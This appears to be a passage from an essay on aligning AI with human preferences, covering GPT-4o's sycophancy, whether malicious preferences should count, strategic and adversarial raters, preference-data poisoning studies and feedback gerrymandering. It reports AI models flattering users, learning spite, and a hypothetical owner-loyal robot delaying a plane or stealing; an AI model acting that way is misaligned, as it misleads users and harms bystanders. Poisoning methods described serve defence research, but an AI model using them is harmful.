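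The trial with users was almost bound to favour the update, because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. If a model learns to win approval by flattery, a test that measures approval will show an improvement. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each release, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when metrics are good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

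This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it does not include an experiment that removes one change at a time, so how much the thumbs-up signal contributed is uncertain. It is still strong evidence that training on approval can contribute to flattery in a real product and that an ordinary trial with users can miss it. Neither of OpenAI's statements about the episode reports any measurement of how the flattery affected users. Researchers could use conversation records to measure how often a chatbot endorses a bad idea and whether users rate those conversations highly, but not to establish that the chatbot made anyone more confident or more reckless, because people who want reassurance may seek out these conversations. To establish that, they would have to randomly assign people to a flattering or a neutral assistant and then measure their judgment, as Gauthier and colleagues did with feeds.

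In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people come to regret. But by the reasoning in Bob's case, a model rewarded for long-term satisfaction also has a stronger incentive to change what satisfies people. For example, someone who has come to depend on a chatbot's praise may be very satisfied with it a year later.

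Asking people what they want from AI gives different results from counting their thumbs-up ratings. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. But respondents meant different things by truthfulness, as some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views.

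These were quick answers from paid survey participants, and they do not show that the same people would reward flattery in a conversation. If some would, their ratings alone could not show whether they want praise or give in to it, as with the doughnut and the salad. Training on thumbs-up ratings treats praise as what they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found that people often distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, a difference that a thumbs-up does not record.

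## The sadist and the envious neighbour: whether a wish to harm others should count

Feeds that polarise and chatbots that flatter harm their own users first. But much of what people want affects others, and some people want others to suffer. A machine that learns such a wish has modelled its user correctly, so a better model of human error will not remove the wish. The designer has to decide whether it should count.

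### Why add up what people want?

A machine that acts for many people cannot give all of them what they want, so it needs a rule for trading one person's preferences off against another's. Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), derives one from three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences among risky prospects are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them. It gives every outcome a number, and the person prefers the prospect with the higher expected number.
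2. The moral ranking of prospects is consistent in the same way.
3. If at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally better. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

The moral ranking must then follow a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

W = a₁ × U₁ + a₂ × U₂ + … + aₙ × Uₙ

Every weight is positive, and if the ranking must also treat people alike, the weights are equal.

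In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use an example with fruit to explain why the utilities add up. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. One coin toss gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and coconuts to both on tails. Another gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of their preferred fruit either way, so neither cares which coin the machine tosses, and the two tosses are equally good. If coconuts for both are worth 0, half the value of pleasing both equals half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. Pleasing both is therefore worth the sum of the other two.

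Utilities must be on a common scale before they can be added. Harsanyi thinks people compare utilities by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes and upbringing, and he admits that no observation can directly test whether they get it right. Russell adds that people must agree on how likely different futures are. When they don't, the weights in the sum shift towards those whose predictions turn out to be correct, a result he published with two colleagues in 2018.

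The theorem holds regardless of why people want what they want, so if hurting Bob raises Alice's utility, that gain counts in favour of hurting him.

### Alice's gain from Bob's loss

In *Human Compatible*, Russell models the problem with two people. Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a coefficient times Bob's:

U_A = w_A + C × w_B

If C, the weight Alice gives Bob's well-being relative to her own, is 0.5, she will give up one unit of her own well-being to bring him more than two units. If C is zero, she is indifferent to his well-being. If C is negative, she gains when Bob loses, which is called negative altruism.

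Suppose an act would lower Bob's well-being by 2 and leave Alice's unchanged. Bob cares only about himself, and Alice is a sadist who gives his well-being a weight, C, of −1.5. The act raises her utility by 3 and lowers his by 2, so a machine that maximizes their total utility gains 1 and should hurt Bob. If the designer sets C to zero, the total falls by 2 and the machine should leave him alone.

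A coefficient of −1.5 is extreme, since Alice would have to care more about Bob's misery than Bob does. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism on similar grounds. He conceded that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to prevail if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, but said that no actual Nazi had a desire that intense. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that weak desires can outweigh the suffering if enough people share them. If each onlooker has a coefficient of only −0.1, each gains 0.2 when Bob loses 2, so eleven onlookers together gain more than he loses. If malice counted at a tenth of its strength, 101 onlookers would still be enough, so Chang concludes that a satisfactory theory must exclude malice entirely.

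Hare also argued that moral intuitions suit ordinary life and may mislead people about fantastic cases. Chang replies that Hare has not shown these intuitions to be mistaken in this case, and that less fantastic cases are easy to find. For example, when the other harms and benefits of an immigration restriction or a discriminatory law are nearly balanced, the satisfaction it gives to prejudiced people could decide the matter.

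### Excluding preferences

Harsanyi would not count preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice at all. He first replaces people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm enough to choose well. This step would remove some cruel preferences, such as a wish for revenge on the wrong person. But a sadist who is well informed and thinks clearly may still want to hurt others, so Harsanyi needs a separate argument for excluding that preference.

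Harsanyi argues that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, and his hunger and health count as much as anyone's, but the hostile part of his personality has "no claim for a hearing". Harsanyi can therefore accept that the sadist enjoys cruelty while denying that this enjoyment gives others a reason to provide it.

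Excluding malicious preferences conflicts with Harsanyi's third assumption, the Pareto principle, unless the designer excludes them before applying the principle. Suppose Alice and Bob each put a coefficient of −1.5 on the other's welfare, and a machine could make each of them worse off by 1. Each would lose 1 and gain 1.5 from the other's loss, so both would want the machine to do it. The Pareto principle then requires the act, while a machine that ignored their malice would count only a total loss of 2. Chang would give the Pareto principle priority and let fairness protect only people willing to invoke it, which would permit the act. Harsanyi's exclusion seems better for a machine meant to benefit people, since all that either person gains from the act is satisfaction at the other's loss.

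Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, wants to justify excluding malicious preferences without appealing to an outside moral code. Political philosophers usually propose rights to protect people from others' malice. Goodin calls these rights output filters because they block certain decisions whatever people want. He prefers input filters, which remove certain preferences before anyone adds them up. A right not to be assaulted would stop a town from having an unpopular family beaten up, but the town could still put its rubbish dump on the family's street because the neighbours dislike them. Goodin also thinks that counting a wish to humiliate someone shows disrespect, even if a right then prevents the humiliation.

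He gives five grounds for laundering preferences:

- People's choices can misrepresent what they want, for example when they lack information.
- People may agree to give up meddling in each other's lives if everyone else does the same.
- Someone may wish not to have a preference, like a man ashamed of his own jealousy.
- A preference may conflict with something else that the person's wants imply.
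- The reason for adding up preferences may itself exclude some of them, as Harsanyi argues.

Goodin uses the fourth ground against the sadist. He argues that humiliating a person is more satisfying than kicking a dog only because society recognises that a person has greater dignity. The sadist's pleasure therefore depends on public policy continuing to respect the people he wants to degrade, and a government that ignores his demands is serving his deeper preference. This argument relies on a particular psychology of sadism, and it does not apply to a man who just wants his neighbour's roses to die. The agreement to stop meddling covers him better, provided that he also has something to fear from his neighbours. Someone powerful enough to have nothing to fear would have no reason to join, and only Harsanyi's argument would still apply to him.

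People also launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers didn't vote on public works the way they had said they would, because they became more concerned for the community during their meetings. Russell's machines learn from everything people do, most of which is private. If a machine learned from how people vote after a public discussion, rather than from what they click on when they're alone, it might have fewer malicious preferences to exclude.

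### Who decides what is antisocial?

Harsanyi lists the preferences he would exclude but offers no test for deciding which other preferences to exclude. He mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, regrets that Nelson gave no clear criterion for it, and leaves the question for another occasion.

Russell's model suggests excluding whatever makes Alice better off when Bob's well-being falls and nothing else changes. This criterion is clear and spares the designer from drawing up a list of vices, but it fails to exclude some prejudice. Chang discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a majority find the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable. Their discomfort lowers their own well-being, so it does not appear in the coefficient. If evicting Bob would lower his well-being by 5 and spare six neighbours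 a discomfort worth 1 each, eviction would raise total well-being even with every coefficient at zero. Williams suggests ignoring any discomfort that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. A machine that did this would have to judge people's opinions as well as their feelings towards Bob.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would instead count only personal preferences, which are about what one gets oneself, and exclude external preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school may favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argues that if external preferences counted, a person's share would depend on how much others like him, which he calls double counting. The legal philosopher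 H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them, and Chang agrees that counting external preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they should not count.

Dworkin argues more convincingly that someone who weighs everyone's preferences equally cannot be neutral about the view that some people's preferences should weigh less. Chang doubts that such neutrality is strictly contradictory, since a utilitarian could think the view false and still count the satisfaction of those who hold it. But the utilitarian would then be sacrificing some people's interests to a view the utilitarian rejects, merely because it was popular.

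Dworkin's rule excludes kindness as well as malice, because kindness can lead to favouritism. Suppose ten people each have a coefficient of 0.5 towards Carol and 0.1 towards Bob, and a machine has one dose of medicine. A unit of benefit to Carol adds 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 to the sum, and a unit to Bob adds 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. Carol gets the medicine unless Bob would benefit more than three times as much. Nobody in the example wishes Bob any harm, so setting negative coefficients to zero would not help him. Harsanyi accepts this kind of partiality and counts people's special concern for family and friends. Dworkin's rule seems fairer for a machine that allocates medicine to strangers, and it still counts Carol's own well-being in full.

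### Punishment and rivalry

Someone who wants a burglar to go to prison wants him to be worse off. A machine that ignored this wish could still support prison. If prison harms the burglar by 5 and prevents burglaries that would harm other people by 8, the net benefit is 3, without counting the victim's anger. If prison prevents nothing, the machine will oppose it. People who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whether or not this protects anyone, will think the machine is wrong. Harsanyi's argument is unlikely to persuade them, because they regard punishment as a matter of justice rather than ill will.

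Rivalry in sport is easier to accommodate. A tennis player wants her opponent to lose, but she would want to win just as much if he didn't mind losing. Her coefficient for his wellbeing can therefore be zero or even positive. He also chose to play, and presumably prefers losing some matches to playing none. A machine that helped her train would serve her wish to win the match, and the designer would have no reason to exclude that wish.

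### Envy and pride

A player who enjoys being better than other people is harder to accommodate. *Human Compatible* adds two terms to Alice's utility, with E for envy and P for pride:

U_A = w_A + C × w_B − E × (w_B − w_A) + P × (w_A − w_B)

Collecting the terms gives:

U_A = (1 + E + P) × w_A + (C − E − P) × w_B

Envy and pride both reduce the coefficient on Bob's well-being, just as sadism does. Suppose Alice is fairly kind (C = 0.2) but also envious (E = 0.2) and proud (P = 0.3). Her coefficient on Bob's well-being is then 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.3, so she is a little happier when he does badly.

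Many ordinary ambitions are for things whose value depends partly on other people not having them, such as a better house than the neighbours' or a place at a selective university. Economists call these positional goods. In his 2019 talk, Russell favoured excluding envy and pride along with sadism, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists positional goods as a separate open problem. The essay's caution seems justified, because a machine that treated every wish for status as malice would ignore part of what nearly everybody wants.

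However, excluding envy and pride may change less than this suggests. If Alice and Bob are equally envious and proud towards each other, Bob loses as much from being behind as Alice gains from being ahead, so these gains and losses cancel when the machine adds the two utilities. The same is true for any number of people who are equally competitive towards each other. In this model, excluding envy and pride affects the machine's decisions only when some people are more competitive than others, when it stops the more competitive people from getting more than their share.

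This works only if the designer removes the terms completely. In the example, if the designer only raises Alice's −0.3 to zero, her coefficient on her own well-being stays at 1.5. Suppose she and Carol, who is neither envious nor proud, both want something that would add 1 to the well-being of whoever gets it. Alice's claim would count for 1.5 and Carol's for 1, so the machine would favour Alice because of her envy.

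### Does behaviour reveal the motive?

A machine could remove the terms completely only if it knew how much of Alice's attitude is envy or pride, and it cannot learn this from her choices between her own well-being and Bob's. Those choices depend only on the ratio of the two coefficients, −0.3/1.5 = −0.2. A mild sadist with a C of −0.2 and no envy or pride would rank every pair of outcomes in the same order as kind but competitive Alice. As with the two Kasparovs, behaviour of this sort cannot distinguish them. The difference matters because the machine should preserve Alice's concern for Bob, which the sadist lacks.

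Experiments can rule out some innocent explanations. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes money-burning games, in which economists study whether people will pay to make others worse off. It distinguishes this behaviour from punishing someone for breaking a social norm. If Alice gives up 1 unit of money to destroy 2 units of a stranger's, and the stranger has done nothing wrong, her net coefficient is probably below −0.5.

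It is often hard to tell whether someone is acting out of malice. A man who reports his neighbour's illegal extension may care about planning law or the light in his kitchen, or he may want to see the neighbour pay for the demolition. If the machine attributes the report to malice, it may ignore a real loss of light. It could avoid guessing at his motive by estimating how much light he loses, counting that as part of his well-being, and giving no weight to any satisfaction he gets from the neighbour's distress. This works less well for discomfort than for light, because a machine can measure light but only the man can report his discomfort. Once he knows that the machine ignores malice, he has a reason to describe his malice as discomfort.

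### Spite that a machine learns from people

In an assistance game, a machine can learn that Alice wants Bob to suffer without adopting that preference. Training a model to imitate people or win their approval does not separate learning about a preference from acquiring it. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that a model trained in these ways could become spiteful, which they define as wanting, at least under some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself.

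If the people who provide demonstrations often retaliate when it does them no good, a model that imitates them may learn to value retaliation. The same could happen if raters prefer vengeful answers. Macé and colleagues think that a general wish to harm everyone is rare, but that a wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is found everywhere and hostility to outsiders is common. They cite a review of research which found that people do not consciously consider deterrence when deciding how to take revenge, and may take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. A model that copied this behaviour could therefore learn to punish even when punishment prevents nothing.

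A model could also attribute spite to people who have none. Negotiators often overestimate how much one side must lose for the other to gain. A model that does not account for this mistake could infer that negotiators want the other side to lose.

Human feedback is only one possible source of malicious preferences in AI. If training selects whichever agent scores highest relative to the others, it rewards agents for harming their rivals. Training can also fail to discourage cruelty if the threat of a harsh punishment is so effective that no agent ever has to carry it out.

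Macé and colleagues suggest filtering spiteful examples out of human feedback, instructing the people who give demonstrations, and selecting agents by their absolute scores. They want machines to be able to punish others for refusing to cooperate, so a filter should not remove all retaliation, but they regard telling spite from useful punishment as an unsolved problem. Other agents might also exploit a machine they believe is free of spite, though Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm. They argue from plausible mechanisms and report no experiments on how often models learn spite in practice.

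### The malicious owner

Setting Alice's coefficient to zero protects Bob only if the machine also counts Bob's own well-being. Suppose an act would raise Alice's well-being by 1 and lower Bob's by 2. A machine that serves Alice alone would still go ahead after excluding her malice, because it counts only her gain of 1. If it served both of them, it would refuse, because their combined well-being would fall by 1. When a machine has a single owner, excluding malice only makes it treat a sadistic owner as indifferent to others.

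In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that a robot loyal only to its owner is dangerous even if the owner is merely indifferent to other people. He imagines that Harriet has an anniversary dinner and a meeting with the UN Secretary-General on the same evening, and her robot delays the Secretary-General's plane so that she can attend both. If Harriet cares about other people, a robot that serves her preferences won't do such a thing. If she doesn't, it may go on to steal money for her. Making her legally liable for everything it does would give it a reason to avoid getting caught, but not a reason to behave well. Even if it broke no law, it would push into queues and walk past a man having a heart attack to keep her ice cream from melting. Russell expects a capable machine to find gaps in any set of rules faster than legislators can close them.

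Russell's alternative is a machine that gives weight to everyone's preferences, but people may not want to buy one. A household robot that weighed everyone's preferences equally might leave its owner without dinner to help people in greater need abroad, which Russell calls the Somalia problem. A buyer who wanted to hurt somebody would have even less reason to choose an impartial machine.

In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell calls misuse a problem about human motivation, "which I don't really have a good solution to". Someone could take the general abilities of a beneficial system and build them into one without safeguards. Some people expect that well-designed superintelligent machines would stop such projects early, but Russell says this does not make him particularly confident.

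In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus similarly worries that solving alignment will not necessarily lead to a good future, because the people in control may have traits such as psychopathy or sadism, or hold fanatical ideologies. Harsanyi's exclusion would not help in that case, because it requires somebody other than the sadist to decide which preferences the machine will ignore.

Russell therefore calls for an international response and for policing, and suggests that AI systems should have to pass safety checks before they go on the internet, as apps do before they enter an app store. In the essay, he expects companies to support strict standards early on, because one company's failure could damage the whole industry. That incentive applies to companies with a reputation to lose, but much less to a person who wants to use a machine to hurt someone. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank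 Herbert's *Dune* depict a complete ban on intelligent machines, but Russell doubts that people would give up the benefits of AI unless something much worse happened first.

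## Dishonest raters and steered feedback

If a machine learns from many people's judgments, one of those people may be able to turn it against others by lying, without owning it. A dishonest rater chooses answers for their effect on the machine, whereas a biased rater makes honest mistakes and a sadist may report his wishes truthfully.

Suppose a developer has five raters and infers from their choices how much weight each gives to humour in a chatbot's answers. Four have a weight of 1, which means they like jokes, and the fifth has a true weight of −1. If all five answer honestly, the mean is 0.6, and a chatbot trained on the mean will make jokes. The fifth rater can make the mean negative by answering as if his weight were below −4. If he answers as if it were −20, the mean is (4 − 20)/5 = −3.2, and the chatbot will avoid jokes. A chatbot trained on the median, which is the middle value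 when the weights are in order, will still make them, because the median is 1 however he answers.

### What one strategic rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who lie to get the model they want. Each of k raters compares n pairs of outputs that the developer chose in advance. A rater's reward function is a weighted sum of known features of the output, and raters choose Boltzmann-rationally. A strategic rater answers as if he had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest social welfare, the average of the raters' true rewards.

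A training method is strategyproof if no rater can increase their own expected reward by answering from false weights, whatever the other raters answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates everyone's weights and picks the policy with the highest total reward, with some allowance for uncertainty. Suppose Nina cares only about humour and Omar only about detail. Style A scores 0.5 on both features, and style B scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on detail. If both raters are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75 and Nina gets 0.5. If Nina pretends to dislike detail as much as Omar likes it, A's total falls to 0.5, so B wins and she gets 0.75. A similar lie works against the other method, MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to do as well as possible for the worst-off rater.

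One dishonest rater can also harm others far more than he helps himself. Suppose no weight can exceed 4, and four raters each give accuracy a weight of 1. The fifth gives references to chess a weight of 1, and nobody cares about bullet points. Answer A scores 0.99 on accuracy. Answer B scores 0.01 on chess and 1 on bullet points. With honest raters, A wins by 3.96 to 0.01. If the fifth rater pretends to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 4, B wins by 4 to 3.96. The true total falls from 3.96 to 0.01, and the fifth rater gains 0.01.

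Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example like this to prove that a single strategic rater can make Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad. The example depends on one rater's largest possible weight matching everyone else's combined. If the cap were 1 instead of 4, this particular lie would fail.

### What strategyproofness costs

Making a method strategyproof limits the social welfare it can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare in the worst case. With five raters, that is a fifth, and collecting more data does not raise this limit.

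The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s. It covers elections in which voters can rank the options in any order and at least three options can win. In such an election, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. The proof turns a training method into a voting rule:

1. Take any election with k voters and treat each option as an action the model could take. Give each voter a reward of 1 for their favourite, just under 1 for their second choice, and almost 0 for everything else.
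2. Train the model on the voters' judgments and declare the action it picks the winner. If the training method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule.
3. By the theorem, the rule must either be a dictatorship or never let more than two options win.
4. If it is a dictatorship, suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The rule picks an action with a total reward of about 1, when another action would have given about k.
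5. If only two options can ever win, suppose everyone ranks both near the bottom. The total reward is then almost 0.

Choosing at random does not avoid the problem. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two options. Suppose five friends each have a different favourite film, and all like a sixth film almost as much. Letting a random friend choose is strategyproof, but nobody will choose the sixth film, even though it would give the group nearly five times as much enjoyment.

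These are worst cases. If raters mostly agree, a dictator's favourite will suit nearly everyone.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by limiting the situations the method has to handle. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. For each rater, find the weights that make their answers most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE), along with the range of other weights that fit the answers reasonably well.
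2. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Because each rater's weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. Score every policy by the reward it would earn under the least favourable of these medians.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The algorithm requires a model that can set each feature independently, so that more humour never means less detail. If the weights are also known exactly, the best policy maximises every feature whose median weight is positive and minimises every feature whose median weight is negative. With an odd number of raters, this is a majority vote on each feature. A rater who likes humour but is in the minority gains nothing by claiming to love it, because his weight is already above the median and raising it doesn't move the median, and claiming to dislike humour could only hurt him.

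In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the weights from noisy answers, and an estimation error can put a median on the wrong side of zero. This leaves raters a small incentive to lie. With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic terms, the bounds are:

gain from lying ≤ C × κ × √(d/n)

loss of social welfare ≤ C × √(d/k) + C × κ* × k × √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, C stands for constants, and κ and κ* are larger when the comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the possible gain from lying. Doubling the number of raters reduces the first part of the loss but doubles the second, unless each rater also makes four times as many comparisons. The welfare bound requires the data to cover only the best policy, while the bound on lying requires each rater's comparisons to cover every policy the model might adopt,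 since a lie could lead to any of them.

These assumptions are strong. Real features often conflict, as brevity and detail do, and a developer may not know all the features people care about. The first part of the welfare bound also relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of raters grows, which happens if the raters' weights are symmetric around the mean, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of −1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of 5. The mean is 1.4, so including the feature would increase social welfare, but the median stays at −1 however many raters there are. The median resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it also ignores strong preferences that are sincere.

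### Votes and consequences

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also disregard how strongly people hold their preferences, but they hold the vote on each question instead of each feature. They assume that weights on known features capture each person's preferences, and don't address how to estimate those weights. Deciding each question by majority vote is then strategyproof, as is letting a randomly chosen person decide it.

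They also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's answers, is strategyproof if raters always pick the option they prefer and the training questions resemble the ones the model will face. An answer then shows only which option a rater prefers, so raters can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. With Boltzmann-rational raters, someone who would honestly pick an option 73% of the time can gain influence by picking it every time.

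The random method does worst when a small group feels very strongly about something that a large majority mildly opposes, and the welfare loss then has no upper limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in real judgments about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. In those cases, the method lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. Still, some of the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers would have been better off with a model that chose at random.

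Another approach is to make honesty in people's own interest. Some researchers have designed payments that reward it, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these often impractical. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), which Russell co-authored, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues look instead for situations in which lying naturally leaves the liar worse off. In their model, several people work while a robot watches, and the robot then acts for all of them. If Harriet keeps the paperclips and staples she makes, pretending to prefer staples leaves her with too many of them. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if people care enough about the direct results of their work, compared with what the robot does later, they do best by being honest, whatever method the robot uses to choose for the group.

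A weaker link also reduces the incentive to lie. In a simple vote with three voters and three options, a voter can gain by lying under a third of possible preferences if the vote has no direct consequences, and under a ninth if the direct consequences matter as much as the result. This approach is promising for robots that learn by watching people at work, but it offers little for RLHF, because someone paid to judge a stranger's conversation with a chatbot loses nothing by lying about it.

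### Raters who want to do damage

A strategic rater lies only when lying gets him something he wants, so a strategyproof method removes his reason to lie. An adversarial rater wants to damage the model or plant some behaviour in it, and he will lie even if honesty would get him better answers, so the developer can only limit the harm.

The two kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart. In 2016, Twitter users took less than 24 hours to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues describe these users as pranksters who wanted offensive entertainment. They were strategic in that sense, but the harm was about the same as if they had set out to ruin the chatbot.

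Researchers call deliberate corruption of training data poisoning, and several studies have examined how much of it an attacker needs. The shares they test are small:

- In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), an early study of poisoned preferences, bad comparisons made up 4.6% of one dataset.
- In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of comparisons were bad. Two models learned to prefer the attacker's answers on nearly all of the poisoned examples, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with one model and 7% with the other.
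- *PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned 1% of the examples used to teach models to follow instructions, which are not preference judgments. In their most vulnerable settings, 11 of 12 models showed the planted behaviour more than 70% of the time, while scores on standard benchmarks fell by at most one percentage point.

If a hundred raters do equal amounts of work, each supplies 1% of the judgments. But measuring an attack as a percentage of the data can make it look harder than it is. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of bad documents was enough to poison the initial training of models of very different sizes, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This may or may not hold for preference judgments.

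In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) prove limits on the damage an attacker can do by changing a share ε of the data, both the judgments and the descriptions of what people were judging. Their learner fits a reward model, sets aside the share ε of the data that is least probable under the model, and refits the model to the rest, repeating this until the fit stops improving. It then chooses a policy that does well even under the worst of the reward functions that fit the data reasonably well.

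How fast the remaining loss grows with ε depends on how well the data cover the possible situations. With full coverage, the guaranteed limit on the loss is roughly proportional to ε. With weaker coverage, it is proportional to √ε or to the fourth root of ε, depending on the assumptions. Cutting the corrupted share from 1% to 0.25% therefore reduces the limit to about a quarter, a half or 71% of its previous value, respectively. Collecting more data does not remove the loss if the corrupted share stays the same. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) prove similar limits, roughly proportional to ε or √ε, for systems in which several agents interact and each has its own preferences.

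In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) protect a method that trains a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, against reversed judgments. For a simple class of models, they can calculate in advance how much reversing a given judgment would change training. Their defence removes or gives less weight to the K comparisons with the largest possible effect, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. This limits what an attacker can achieve but lowers accuracy somewhat when the data are clean.

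Both defences need the developer to supply a limit on the amount of corruption, as does the one in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026). The guarantee no longer applies if the limit is too low, and the learner throws away good data if it is too high. The guarantees also cover only simple models. Mandal and colleagues tested theirs in a simulated grid and left tests on language models for future work.

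A more basic problem is that the least probable judgments are not necessarily false. If 5% of raters sincerely disagree with everyone else, a learner that discards the least probable 5% of judgments to protect against liars may discard theirs.

### Steering honest judgments

Even if every rater is honest, whoever hands out the work can influence what the model learns. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives an example with two chatbot responses, one about health and one about politics, and two raters, Alice and Bob, who each have time to judge one. Alice is more likely than Bob to call the health response unsafe, and Bob is more likely to call the politics response unsafe. If Alice judges the politics response and Bob the health response, the model will probably learn that both are safe. If they swap, it will probably learn that both are unsafe.

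Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of control can be complete. In their example, 27 people rank three options, and each of the three pairwise comparisons has a majority of 15 to 12. Each person answers only one comparison, so nine people answer each. Someone who knew all the rankings could assign the comparisons so that each majority is either confirmed by 7 to 2 or reversed by 6 to 3, in any combination. This works only if the group is closely divided. A majority of 23 to 4 could not be reversed, because the four dissenters would face at least five opponents in any group of nine.

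A real organiser would have to guess how people will answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on existing datasets in which the same people had judged many items. A program predicted each person's judgments of new items from their past judgments, then assigned people to items to get as many "unsafe" judgments as possible. It could not change how many items each person judged or how many people judged each item, and in the chatbot data it also had to keep each item's mix of demographic groups. The researchers trained a model on the real judgments of the people the program picked, and compared this model with ones trained on assignments that ignored past judgments.

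In the main test, 104 people each judged the safety of three chatbot responses. The researchers divided the data in two ways. In one split, models trained on ordinary assignments flagged 15.6% of new responses as unsafe, and models trained on steered assignments flagged 72.4%. In the other, the figures were 0% and 5.0%. In a larger dataset, the increases were about 9 and 6 percentage points, though the 6-point increase could be due to chance. Steering can therefore have a very large effect, but these results are not evidence that it usually does.

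The program could also steer the model's ratings up or down. In a dataset of 48 people's ratings of hazards in road videos, steering upwards raised the model's average rating by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and steering downwards lowered it by 3.5. The downward-steered model predicted people's ratings almost as accurately as the ordinary models did, so an accuracy test would probably not have exposed it.

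The program needs data on what each rater is harsh about. It cannot simply pick harsh raters, because everyone's workload is fixed, and someone who is harsh about everything adds the same harshness whichever videos they rate. When the researchers kept each person's past deviations from the typical rating but shuffled which videos they belonged to, the gap between the upward- and downward-steered models fell from 7.0 points to about zero. With 16 past ratings per person, the gap was 2.3 points, and with 64 it was 4.9.

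One remedy is to take some of the choice away from the organiser. When a public rule that ignored past judgments decided half of the assignments, the gap in the video test fell from 7.04 points to 2.76, with no loss of judgments. The drop was similar with a second type of model. Requiring each person to judge a fixed number of items of each kind also helped with the videos, but not clearly with the chatbot responses. Both remedies leave the organiser some influence, and all of these tests used recorded judgments rather than a live project.

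An audit that counts how many judgments each person and each demographic group contributed would not detect the steering, because the steered and ordinary assignments have identical counts. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors also record who judged which items, what rule assigned them, and what the organiser knew about them beforehand. Methods that remove false judgments or discourage lying do not address the problem, because the raters are already honest. A method that models each rater separately, like the median algorithm, could in principle work out what Alice would have said about health, but only if she had judged enough responses about health, and the organiser decides whether she gets any.

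## Proposals to aim at something other than preferences

If a developer caught every liar and distributed the rating work fairly, the resulting machine would serve what people honestly want. Some critics think this is still the wrong aim, because even honest preferences can be irrational, changeable or malicious.

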